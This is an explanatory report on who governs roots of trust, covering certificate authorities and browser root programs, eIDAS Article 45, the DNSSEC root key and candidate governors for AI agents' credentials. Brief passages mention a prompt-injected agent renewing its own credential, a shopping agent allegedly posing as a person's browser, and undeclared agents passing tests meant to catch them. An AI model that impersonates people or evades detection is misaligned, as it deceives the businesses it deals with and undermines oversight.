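The main reason to expect a lower *q* for large CAs is that removing one disrupts more websites. *New Directions* examined Mozilla's record from 2008 to mid-2017. In that time, Mozilla removed or distrusted 13 certificates, and none of the CAs it acted against after an incident was among the ten largest. Over the same period, CAs issued certificates without authorization 193 times and for unregistered domains 1,614 times. Symantec's removal soon afterwards showed that size did not fully protect a CA, but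 by then Symantec's customers had a free alternative in Let's Encrypt, which issued more than half of all certificates.

Browsers treated Let's Encrypt more leniently than Entrust. In 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had skipped a required check for about 3 million certificates. It revoked roughly 1.7 million by the deadline but left more than a million in place to avoid breaking websites. No browser removed it. Its conduct may explain this, since it fixed the bug within hours and reported it openly, and the remaining certificates would expire within 90 days. But browser makers probably also had few practical ways to penalize a CA of that size.

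People harmed by false certificates have even less leverage. *New Directions* points out that website owners pay CAs, while the visitors who could lose their passwords pay nothing and so can't take their money elsewhere. It proposes that users buy insurance against false certificates. The insurer would vet websites and pay out if it vouched for an impostor, which would give it a direct reason to be careful. But *New Directions* concedes that many readers will doubt users would pay the premiums.

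### Google as judge and competitor

Browser makers can end a CA's business without a vote or a court order, and a removed CA has no independent tribunal to appeal to. *New Directions* says the browser makers are now "their own watchmen". Google and Microsoft also compete with the CAs they judge. In September 2025, Google Trust Services had 8.9% of unexpired certificates and Microsoft had 3.5%, according to *Another Sleeping Giant*. Google and Mozilla also help fund Let's Encrypt, which had 46.5%.

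Defenders of the system reply that most of its evidence is public. CAs must publish incident reports, and anyone can question them. Public debate can change decisions, as it did with Symantec's timetable. A browser maker that removed a rival on a flimsy pretext would have to explain itself to well-informed critics, though they couldn't overrule it.

The separate root stores provide another check. Apple, Google and Mozilla never accepted Fina, so Microsoft's more permissive policy did not endanger most of their users. But the separation gives CAs less protection. A CA needs to work in every major browser, so Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each have something close to a veto over it. Users can't easily hold browser makers to account either, since few people choose a browser for its root store.

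Google's withdrawal of P-256 is the best recent evidence that Google will adopt rules that burden its own CA. Hurst found that WE1, an issuing CA at Google Trust Services, had signed 65% of the affected certificates. Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy and Microsoft have no affected keys. Chrome announced the rule in December, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. Hurst is well informed but not neutral, having founded Google Trust Services.

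This evidence is limited because the rule applied to a type of key, so Google did not have to find its own CA, Google Trust Services, at fault. Nobody knows whether Google would remove that CA after years of broken promises. The Forum did not vote on the rule, which also shows how much Chrome can do alone.

### Governments that want their own roots

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate. The authorities could then intercept connections to sites such as Google and Facebook, present false certificates under that root, and read the traffic. Browsers normally accept any root that a device's owner adds, because companies need this for their internal systems. But in August, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the Kazakh certificate even for people who had installed it. When the government tried again with a new root in December 2020,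 the three companies and Microsoft blocked it.

This is probably the clearest case of browser makers using their power to protect people. It is also an extreme use of that power, because a few American companies overruled a government inside its own country.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions led CAs to revoke many Russian websites' certificates, so the Russian government set up a national CA to issue replacements. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) notes that Chrome and Firefox do not accept this CA, so visitors to sites that rely on it have to use another browser or add its root themselves. The national CA keeps those sites running, but it could also issue false certificates for any other site, as Kazakhstan did.

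Azevedo and colleagues examined about 232,000 popular domains in the EU and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). American CAs had issued 75.9% of the EU certificates and 77.8% of the BRICS ones. Russian CAs had issued only 0.24% of the certificates for Russian domains. That figure probably understates the use of Russia's national CA, because the domain list came from Chrome users, who would see warnings on sites that use its certificates. Moving to local CAs would only partly reduce dependence on the United States, because all four major root programs are American.

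### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The EU has tried to take some of this power by law. A revision to eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity and signatures, took effect in May 2024. Article 45 requires browsers to recognize *qualified website authentication certificates* (QWACs) and display the identity in them in a user-friendly way. National authorities decide which companies may issue QWACs.

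| Power | Who holds it for QWACs |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | EU lawmakers and the Commission, using European standards |
| Admitting issuers | National supervisory bodies |
| Auditing issuers | Accredited assessment firms, which the issuers pay |
| Removing issuers | National supervisory bodies, with limited emergency measures for browsers |

The European Commission argued that people should be able to see which company is behind a website, and that public authorities are more accountable than browser makers. EU law makes qualified issuers liable for damage they cause and presumes fault unless they show otherwise. Root programs give victims of false certificates no such right to compensation. The Commission denied that the rules would enable surveillance, and the final text says the rules do not affect browsers' freedom to choose how to secure connections.

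Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023. They warned that any member state could get an issuer accepted throughout the EU, and that false certificates from that issuer could then be used to intercept traffic from people in other countries. Browsers would be unable to remove the issuer without the state's agreement, or to impose stricter security checks than the EU's standards allowed.

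The final text only partly addresses these objections. A browser that has substantiated concerns about a breach may take precautions against particular certificates, but must notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser to end those precautions. The supervisor therefore makes the final decision, and it may be slow or unwilling to act against a company in its own country.

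*Another Sleeping Giant* adds that most of the major real-world interceptions involved European CAs, including DigiNotar, and expresses doubt that general IT auditors would catch such problems. Both DigiNotar and Fina were under European supervision when they failed. But a few cases can't establish that public supervision is worse, and Symantec, an American CA, also failed even though outside auditors had repeatedly examined it.

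If "recognize" means only that a browser must display the company's name from a QWAC, while an ordinary certificate secures the connection, a bad issuer could mislead people about a company but could not intercept their traffic. The browser makers were still negotiating for this separation in September 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk. Displaying the name may achieve little, judging by how few people noticed company names from Extended Validation certificates.

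### The DNS root key

DNS has a root of trust with much more public procedures. The DNSSEC extension lets domain owners sign their DNS records. The chain of signatures ends at one key for the whole system, the *root key signing key*. ICANN, a nonprofit in California that coordinates domain names, controls the private half of this key. *Resolvers*, the servers that look up names, use the public half as their trust anchor.

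ICANN normally uses the private key only four times a year, in ceremonies that involve volunteers from outside the organization. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, from the part of ICANN that runs them, publishes each agenda. A typical ceremony goes as follows:

1. Staff take the hardware that holds the key out of a safe, while cameras stream the room to the public.
2. At least three of the site's seven outside key holders provide smartcards that activate the hardware.
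3. The hardware signs the working keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months.
4. Staff lock everything away and publish the recordings and logs.

A separate group of seven key holders protects the backup, and five of them must take part to restore it. No single employee can secretly use the key, and outsiders can check what it signed. DigiNotar, by contrast, had no record of when its staff had activated their keys.

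Until 2016, the US Commerce Department had to authorize changes to the root zone. Its contract with ICANN ended that October, although four US states sued to stop the handover. Groups representing businesses, governments, engineers and internet users can now jointly reject ICANN's budgets and remove its directors. ICANN remains subject to US law, so it is not fully international.

In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's .ru domain from the root. ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral. Russian websites therefore kept their names in the global system, but many lost their certificates.

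### Replacing the key in 2018 and 2026

ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time on October 11, 2017. Any resolver that checked signatures but did not have the new key would have stopped finding websites. Shortly before the date, some resolvers reported that they still had only the old key. ICANN could not tell how many users this would affect, so it postponed the change by a year.

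ICANN used the postponement to contact resolver operators and software developers who had not added the new key, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover Updates and Observations*. The change went ahead on October 11, 2018. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports minimal disruption, far below the level at which the community had agreed to reverse the change. It isn't clear how much the delay helped. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) concedes that the signals that led to the postponement were confusing, and that operators turned out to be well prepared.

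The second change happened on October 11, 2026. ICANN had published the new key 21 months earlier, although resolvers that update automatically need to see a key for only 30 days before trusting it. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted the key before the change. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, expected that most people would not notice, except perhaps where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

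ICANN announced on October 15 that the switch to the new root zone key had gone as planned, but said it was assessing reports of affected systems (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated complaints. One administrator reported undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and a user found that his ASUS router had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

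The next change will also replace the signature algorithm, and its timetable is much slower than Chrome's. ICANN plans to generate the new key in April 2027 and retire the current algorithm, RSA, in 2029. ICANN's *Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes the public consultation, which drew 12 submissions. Some respondents objected that the plan had no criteria for adjusting its schedule. ICANN promised to publish criteria but kept the plan's structure.

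The new algorithm is ECDSA, which can use several elliptic curves. If ICANN uses P-256, the usual choice in DNS, it will introduce that curve just after Chrome stops accepting it from CAs. ICANN may have to reconsider, because it completed the consultation months before the US government's warning in December. Wide consultation helped ICANN avoid breaking resolvers, but could be a serious handicap if an algorithm failed suddenly.

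### What went with timely correction

The best evidence concerns automatic updates. Chrome, which can block keys remotely, stopped accepting eMudhra's guessable keys days before some server software did. Chrome also had a team on call with the authority to decide, so updates don't explain the whole difference, but without updates the decision would have reached users much more slowly.

Public evidence also helped, but only when somebody acted on it. The certificates for 1.1.1.1, for example, were overlooked for a long time. Public incident reports let Google document Entrust's record over several years, but they also show that Google tolerated the problems for that long.

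It probably also matters that whoever decides whether to remove an issuer does not depend on its fees. Browser makers, rather than the auditors that Symantec and Entrust paid, forced the two companies out of the public CA business. But auditors have no power to remove a CA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money.

The evidence that larger certificate authorities take longer to distrust is weaker than it looks. Google took about 19 months from its first proposal to reject all of Symantec's old certificates, and less than five months to stop accepting new ones from Entrust. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Symantec's old systems after about eight months, which is the comparable figure. Entrust was much smaller, but Google also had better tools by 2024, including the cutoff based on log dates.

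The DNS root key has the most careful procedures and has had no known compromise. It is also easier to govern than the web's roots, because there is one key, one operator and no competing issuers to admit or remove. Two planned replacements of the key are good evidence that ICANN can prepare for a change, but nobody has seen how it would respond to a stolen key. These comparisons also leave out undiscovered failures.

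## Who should govern a root of trust for agents

Google can remove a certificate authority from its trusted list because billions of people browse with Chrome, and ICANN controls the DNS root because nearly all software starts looking up names there. Nobody has a comparable position with agents yet. Several companies, industry groups and public bodies could acquire one, so it is still undecided who should govern a root of trust for agents, and whether anyone needs to.

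### The argument for a governed root

The argument has four premises:

1. Suppliers will receive so many orders from strangers' agents that they can't check each one by hand.
2. Software can check a stranger only if the stranger's credential leads to a trust anchor the supplier already accepts, so the two sides need shared anchors.
3. Some issuers will fail, so somebody must be able to remove an issuer on behalf of many suppliers at once.
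4. Whoever has that power could misuse it, so it needs rules and some way to challenge decisions.

If all four hold, somebody should govern the anchors that agents share.

The easiest premise to doubt is that agents will place a large volume of orders. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Mastercard cited research in July putting agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. An agent's average purchase was therefore about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first business uses to catch on, but most invoices pass between firms that already know each other. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) notes that automated traffic made up 53% of web activity in 2025, but that figure includes crawlers and other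 bots, so it is weak evidence about orders. Agents will probably come to place many orders, and trust anchors take years to reach suppliers' software, but there is still time to experiment.

A supplier can already fetch an agent's key from manufacturer.example, using the DNS root and the CAs in its root store as shared anchors. Domain names therefore support the second premise, but they also show that the anchors needn't be new. Raskar and colleagues raise a weaker objection to the view, held by some people, that domain names make new anchors unnecessary. They argue that a website certificate proves only ownership of a domain and reveals nothing about an agent's code or behaviour. Private agreements do avoid shared anchors, but they don't help with a first order. Self-certifying identifiers such as KERI's don't help either, because they don't show which company is behind a key.

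One objection to the third premise is that suppliers could each drop bad issuers themselves or subscribe to a blocklist. Email works somewhat like this. Many mail servers reject messages from addresses on lists kept by organizations such as Spamhaus, and an administrator who dislikes one list can switch to another. But a small supplier would probably keep whichever list came with its software, so the software maker would have the power to remove issuers. The premise therefore still holds, though several organizations with that power could compete.

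The usual worry about the fourth premise is that it would delay blocking an issuer. Browser makers blocked eMudhra's keys within hours because they didn't have to call a vote. Rules can avoid this delay by letting a small team block an issuer immediately and hear its appeal afterwards.

The argument therefore supports governing whichever trust anchors agents share. It doesn't establish that there should be only one root, or that anyone needs to create a new organization.

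### Who can refuse an unverified agent

A governor needs somebody to enforce its decisions. Browsers do this on the web, and a browser maker doesn't lose a sale when it blocks a site. A supplier does lose one when it turns away an order. Let *m* be its profit on a genuine order, *L* its loss on a false one, and *f* the share of unverified orders that are false. Refusing all of them pays only if:

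*f* × *L* > (1 − *f*) × *m*

Suppose the supplier would earn $4,000 on the valve housings if the order were genuine, but lose $25,000 in metal and machine time if it were false. Refusing every unverified order would save the supplier money only if more than about 14% of them (4,000 ÷ 29,000) were false. If fewer were false, it would do better to accept them, and better still to phone the buyer first.

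Others could refuse on the supplier's behalf:

| Who could refuse | How | What refusing costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Blocks the agent for all its sellers | Commission, and perhaps some sellers |
| Maker of order-processing software | Sets the software to hold unverified orders | Little, unless customers switch |
| Web security company, such as Cloudflare | Blocks the agent's connection | Little, unless customers complain |
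| Bank or payment network | Declines the payment | A fee |
| AI developer | Cuts off access to its model | The operator's custom |
| Insurer | Excludes unverified orders from its cover | Some premiums, but it also avoids claims |

Makers of order-processing software, such as SAP and Oracle, seem closest to browser makers. One default setting could protect thousands of suppliers, and could hold an order until someone confirms it by phone instead of rejecting it. But companies often run old or heavily customized versions of this software. The makers also sell to the buyers, who may not want their agents' orders delayed.

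Marketplaces have mixed motives. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as a person's browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep showing advertisements to shoppers. Both claims could be true. A marketplace that sells its own shopping agent is a poor judge of which rival agents to admit.

The dispute also shows a problem with refusing only agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people, and that capable agents increasingly pass the tests designed to catch them. It would be safer to require a credential for every large order on credit, whether a person or an agent places it.

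Shifting losses can work even when no one refuses transactions outright. From October 2015, US merchants without chip-card terminals generally had to bear the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card. The card networks could impose this because they already stood between merchants and banks. For orders paid by invoice, an insurer is the party most likely to do the same. It could make checking the credential a condition of covering a supplier against false orders, and it would lose money if its own requirements were too lax.

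### Platforms, cloud firms and AI developers

Large technology companies can already stop an agent as well as revoke its credential. A cloud firm can shut down the server the agent runs on, and an AI developer can cut off its access to the model. Either action would immediately stop a prompt-injected agent that keeps renewing its credential.

Apple's developer certificates are the nearest precedent. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had used to distribute a data-collecting app to consumers, which broke Apple's rules. Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working until Apple restored the certificate about a day later. Apple acted quickly against a very large company, but Facebook had no independent body to appeal to.

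Microsoft and Amazon both offer identity services for their business customers' agents. The main objection to letting such a company govern the root of trust is that it would put its own customers first. Reid and colleagues observe that a commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control, and that agents a business runs on its own servers have no comparable issuer. A manufacturer that ran its purchasing agent on an open-weight model in its own data centre could have no one to issue that agent an identity.

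Competition among platforms, the safeguard usually cited, protects a manufacturer less when it relies on them for a root of trust than when it is choosing a host. A manufacturer that one host treats badly can go to another, but with platforms as roots, it would need every major platform's approval to reach all its suppliers.

Certificate companies have a similar conflict of interest. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes an "AI Agent Passport" that names the agent's owner and an accountable person and lists permitted operations. DigiCert also runs a public agent registry and can automatically end an agent's session. The software is on general sale, according to *DigiCert AI trust manager enhances security*. DigiCert could be a competent issuer, but because it sells these credentials, it shouldn't also decide which issuers to remove.

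### Payment networks

Visa and Mastercard have the most relevant experience. A chip-card terminal holds the networks' public keys, the networks certify banks' keys, and the banks certify cards. The networks also have rules for disputes and money to settle them.

The card networks are also furthest along with agents. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) dates Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to October 2025 and reports that both networks have processed agents' payments in production since December 2025. Under Visa's protocol, an approved agent signs its requests so merchants can recognize it. By October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners and expected to double that number within months. Its chief executive nevertheless told investors that agent payments would remain a very small part of its business in 2027.

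In November Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents (PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026)). The same month, it extended its Agentic Ready programme from banks to merchants and their payment providers, who test how to recognize trustworthy agents. More than 85 companies joined in Europe, where over 40 banks already take part, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026) reports more than 50 partners in Asia and the Pacific. These numbers show that Visa can recruit companies to vet agents, but they don't measure how often those companies refuse one.

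If the supplier invoices the $40,000 order with payment due in 30 days, a bank would decline the payment only after the supplier had cut the metal, too late to protect the supplier. The supplier could instead ask for a $25,000 deposit on a company card, which Visa's European programme also covers. An illustrative 2% fee on the deposit would cost the supplier $500, an eighth of its expected profit. Visa and Mastercard earn such fees, so they have a reason to favour credentials that lead to card payments.

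Exclusion can also be harsh. Banks consult a Mastercard list of merchants that other banks have dropped, and an entry normally stays there for five years. Usually, only the bank that added a merchant can have it removed. A similar list of agent operators would deter fraud but would need a better appeal process.

### Industry bodies

Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, argues for governance by industry bodies in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He says no single company can or should underpin every agent's transactions, and warns against a patchwork of proprietary systems. Shikiar has an interest in the answer because the alliance is itself an industry body, but he cites a real record. The alliance's standards support passkeys, which replace passwords on billions of accounts.

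In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on how people delegate actions to agents. Its existing payments group began developing rules for agents' purchases, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which both record what a user authorized. The alliance is developing standards and has not announced an issuer or a root for agents.

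The FIDO Alliance has a little-known precedent for running a root of trust, its Metadata Service. The service publishes a signed list of certified security keys and similar devices, along with the trust anchors for verifying them and warnings about compromised device models. Websites can use the list to refuse bad devices, although many consumer sites don't check it. The Alliance could publish a similar list of agent issuers.

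The alliance's main difficulty would be independence. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the new group at its launch, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* notes that the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. A separate board that excludes issuers and their largest customers could decide on removals, but the alliance would have to create and fund it.

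The Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing KYA-OS, a specification for agents' identities and delegated authority. Vouched, which sells identity verification, donated it in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) quotes its director as saying that centralized identity systems break down between organizations. KYA-OS has three levels and supports revocation only from Level 2 up. At any level, a supplier would still need to choose which issuers to trust, so the specification doesn't remove the need for a governor.

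The Linux Foundation has a closer precedent for an issuer, since it provided administrative support to Let's Encrypt in its early years. The foundation now hosts Agent Name Service, whose Technical Steering Committee guides the project's technical direction and settles escalated decisions. Engineers on such a committee may be good at judging a protocol, but deciding whether to cut off a manufacturer's issuer also requires investigators and lawyers.

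Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to bring the parties together on identity. No such body had done so when they wrote in August.

### The legal-entity registry

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) is a strong candidate for one part of the job, identifying the company behind an agent. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators promoted a 20-character code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), because they had struggled to tell who owed what to whom. GLEIF runs the system, and public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversee it.

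The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, turns the code into a signed credential. It uses KERI, and its credentials trace back to GLEIF as the root of trust, according to Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity*. GLEIF now proposes to add an Agent Mandate Credential. With the purchasing agent, it could work as follows:

1. An issuer that GLEIF has approved gives the manufacturer a vLEI.
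2. Another credential identifies the purchasing manager and her role.
3. She signs a mandate for the agent, with a $40,000 limit, a list of permitted suppliers and an expiry date.
4. The agent sends the whole chain with its order.
5. The supplier's software checks the chain up to GLEIF's key, looks for revocations and compares the order with the mandate.

This answers more of the supplier's questions than a domain name does, and a fraudster with a similarly named company would have a different LEI. But the mandate is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined the mandate's data format or settled whether an agent may delegate part of its mandate. It also says the design can't scale without a standard way for payment providers to check the mandate. In one demonstration, customers verified a company's chat and voice agents, but Kech describes it as a prototype. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) offers another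 way to bind agents to LEIs, but it is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

The best evidence for GLEIF's approach comes from securities trading. Since January 2018, EU rules have barred investment firms from trading for clients that are eligible for an LEI but don't have one. The number of LEIs roughly doubled in the year before the rules took effect, as companies faced being turned away without one. Regulators still had to allow a six-month grace period because too many clients weren't ready and refusing them threatened to stop business.

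Only about 3 million entities have LEIs, so most small manufacturers would have to pay for one. GLEIF's income depends on fees from LEI issuers, so it has a reason to favour a wider role for LEIs and perhaps to hesitate before removing a large issuer. Public oversight reduces this risk. GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) says that automated checks will show immediately when a credential is revoked, but we can't infer from this how quickly GLEIF would act against an issuer.

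### Governments and international bodies

Governments keep the company registers that private issuers copy from. They are also the only candidates that can both hold an issuer liable for its mistakes and give a removed issuer a hearing in court.

Their work on agents is mostly at an earlier stage. NIST writes guidance but doesn't issue credentials. PYMNTS reported in August that the US intelligence community planned to start piloting identity tools this fall. Those tools are for government systems, so they won't help a supplier of valve housings.

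The European Commission's business wallet is more relevant. Under its November 2025 proposal, companies could use the wallet to prove their identity and their representatives' powers throughout the EU. Public bodies would have to accept it, but private suppliers would not, so there would still be no gatekeeper. EU wallet rules allow a company's LEI as an optional attribute, which could connect the two systems. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, see these wallets as a foundation for agents.

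The strongest objection is that a government could issue false credentials for spying, as Kazakhstan did with website certificates. Limiting each state's issuers to companies on its own register would reduce the damage, because a hostile state could then impersonate only its own companies.

Electronic passports use this arrangement. Each country signs its own citizens' passports, and border officials elsewhere decide which countries' keys to accept. The UN's aviation agency helps distribute the keys but doesn't judge whether a traveller is honest. Rival states can take part because none has to accept another's root for its own citizens.

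The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is one candidate to run a similar scheme, but its members could probably agree on a format more easily than on who may remove an issuer. The ITU published the first version of X.509, the certificate format, in 1988. In 2012, however, the United States and many European countries refused to sign a revised ITU treaty, partly because they feared more government control of the internet.

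### Doing without a shared root

Manufacturers and suppliers have exchanged electronic orders for decades under private agreements, often swapping certificates by hand. These agreements spread power widely, and one firm's mistake doesn't cut a buyer off from everyone else. The same arrangement would suit the manufacturer's regular suppliers.

Without a shared root, a new buyer would have to prepay or wait for a phone call. At ten minutes a call, a supplier with five new buyers a week would spend less than an hour on calls, while one with 5,000 would need 833 hours, or about 21 full-time staff. Doing without a shared root is therefore reasonable for expensive custom parts but unworkable for cheap data that agents buy from thousands of strangers.

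### The candidates compared

The entries below are judgements, and some concern powers that the candidates haven't yet used.

| Candidate | Power to remove an issuer | Independence from issuers | Appeal | Openness to small operators | Reach across rival states | Speed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms and AI developers | Strong on their own services | Low, as several also issue identities | Usually the company's own process | Good for customers, poor for others | Limited by national law | Minutes |
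| Payment networks | Strong for their own payments | Medium | Network rules, mainly between banks | Through a bank or payment provider | Broken by sanctions | Minutes to hours |
| Industry bodies | None yet for agents | Low to medium | Not yet created | Open standards, but members have more say | Medium | Slow without a permanent team |
| GLEIF | Strong within its own system | Medium, because of its fees | GLEIF, under public oversight | Registered firms that pay a yearly fee | Good for identity | Quick checks, untested removal |
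| Governments | Strong at home | Medium, as some run issuers | Courts | Good for registered firms | Poor without mutual recognition | Often slow |
| No shared root | Each supplier, for itself | High | The supplier | Poor for newcomers | Good where two firms agree | Varies widely |

Few candidates can both act quickly and offer an independent appeal. The companies that could act in minutes mostly judge complaints themselves, while courts are independent but slow. No candidate seems suited to control everything an agent has to prove.

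### Separate roots for separate claims

Different bodies could govern different claims. GLEIF itself separates the identity of an organization from the authority it delegates and the limits on that authority. A practical division for purchasing agents might be:

- company registers or GLEIF for the operator's identity;
- banks and payment networks for authority to pay;
- chip makers and AI developers for attestation of the running model.

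The manufacturer would still sign the mandate to buy, because no outsider can know what the manufacturer wanted. Its bank, for example, can confirm that the bank will pay $40,000 without knowing whether the manufacturer needs valve housings. GLEIF lists the buyer's bank among five candidates for checking an agent's limits when the agent acts. The bank could keep the running total that individual suppliers can't see, provided it knew about orders as well as payments.

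Attestation is the least ready. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform offers optional hardware monitoring. According to GLEIF, proving that an agent is running the authorized configuration at the moment it acts is still an open problem. A chip maker also has a clear interest in a rule that accepts only certain hardware, so suppliers shouldn't require attestation for ordinary orders yet.

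The supplier's software would have to confirm that the separate credentials belong together:

key that signed the order = key in the mandate = key in the attestation

company in the identity credential = company that signed the mandate = company in the bank's promise

Without these checks, a fraudster could send a genuine credential for the manufacturer along with a mandate from a shell company.

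Splitting the job limits what one bad governor can do. An attacker who compromised the payment root could promise money but couldn't create the manufacturer's identity. The cost is more outages. If each of three services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work:

0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time

At least one of the services is down for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for a single service. A supplier of custom parts can wait, and it could also skip attestation for this order. It would check the manufacturer's identity and mandate, ask for the $25,000 deposit, and book the machine once the bank had confirmed the deposit.

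### An order between states that reject each other's issuers

Now suppose the manufacturer and the supplier are in rival countries. Each government has told companies to reject credentials from the other's issuers, but trade in valve housings remains legal. The supplier's software therefore has no accepted trust anchor for the manufacturer's national credential. The software should hold the order instead of treating it as fraud.

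GLEIF offers the best chance of a common identity, because its public overseers include authorities from both the United States and China. The supplier could look up the manufacturer's LEI in GLEIF's public database and check its vLEI. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes Project Aperta, a prototype that used LEIs to identify firms across borders. Commercial banks took part in the tests, but the project concerned financial data, so it is only modest evidence that the approach would work for purchase orders. Either government could also forbid firms from relying on GLEIF, and GLEIF, as a Swiss foundation, has to follow Swiss law.

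Payment is harder to keep neutral. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. Cards from Russian banks still worked inside Russia, on a domestic system, but not abroad. A single payment root run by either company would split in the same way.

Exporters have an older solution, the confirmed letter of credit. The manufacturer's bank promises to pay when the supplier presents agreed shipping documents, and a bank the supplier trusts adds its own promise. If the two countries' banks won't deal with each other directly, a bank in a third country may be able to connect them. The purchase could then go as follows:

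1. The supplier confirms the manufacturer's identity through GLEIF, or through a domain name and a company register if its government rejects GLEIF.
2. The manufacturer signs the mandate with a key tied to that identity.
3. The manufacturer's bank issues the letter of credit, and a bank the supplier trusts confirms it.
4. The supplier starts cutting only after its own bank has verified the confirmation.

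The supplier relies on a bank that has promised its own money and that the supplier can sue at home, so it no longer needs to accept the rival state's issuers or any attestation from a chip maker it distrusts. The paperwork may take days and the fees may use up much of the profit on a $40,000 order, so this method suits large or repeated purchases better.

If either government prohibits the sale, no arrangement of roots should get around the ban. The supplier would then need to verify the manufacturer's identity to know that it must refuse.
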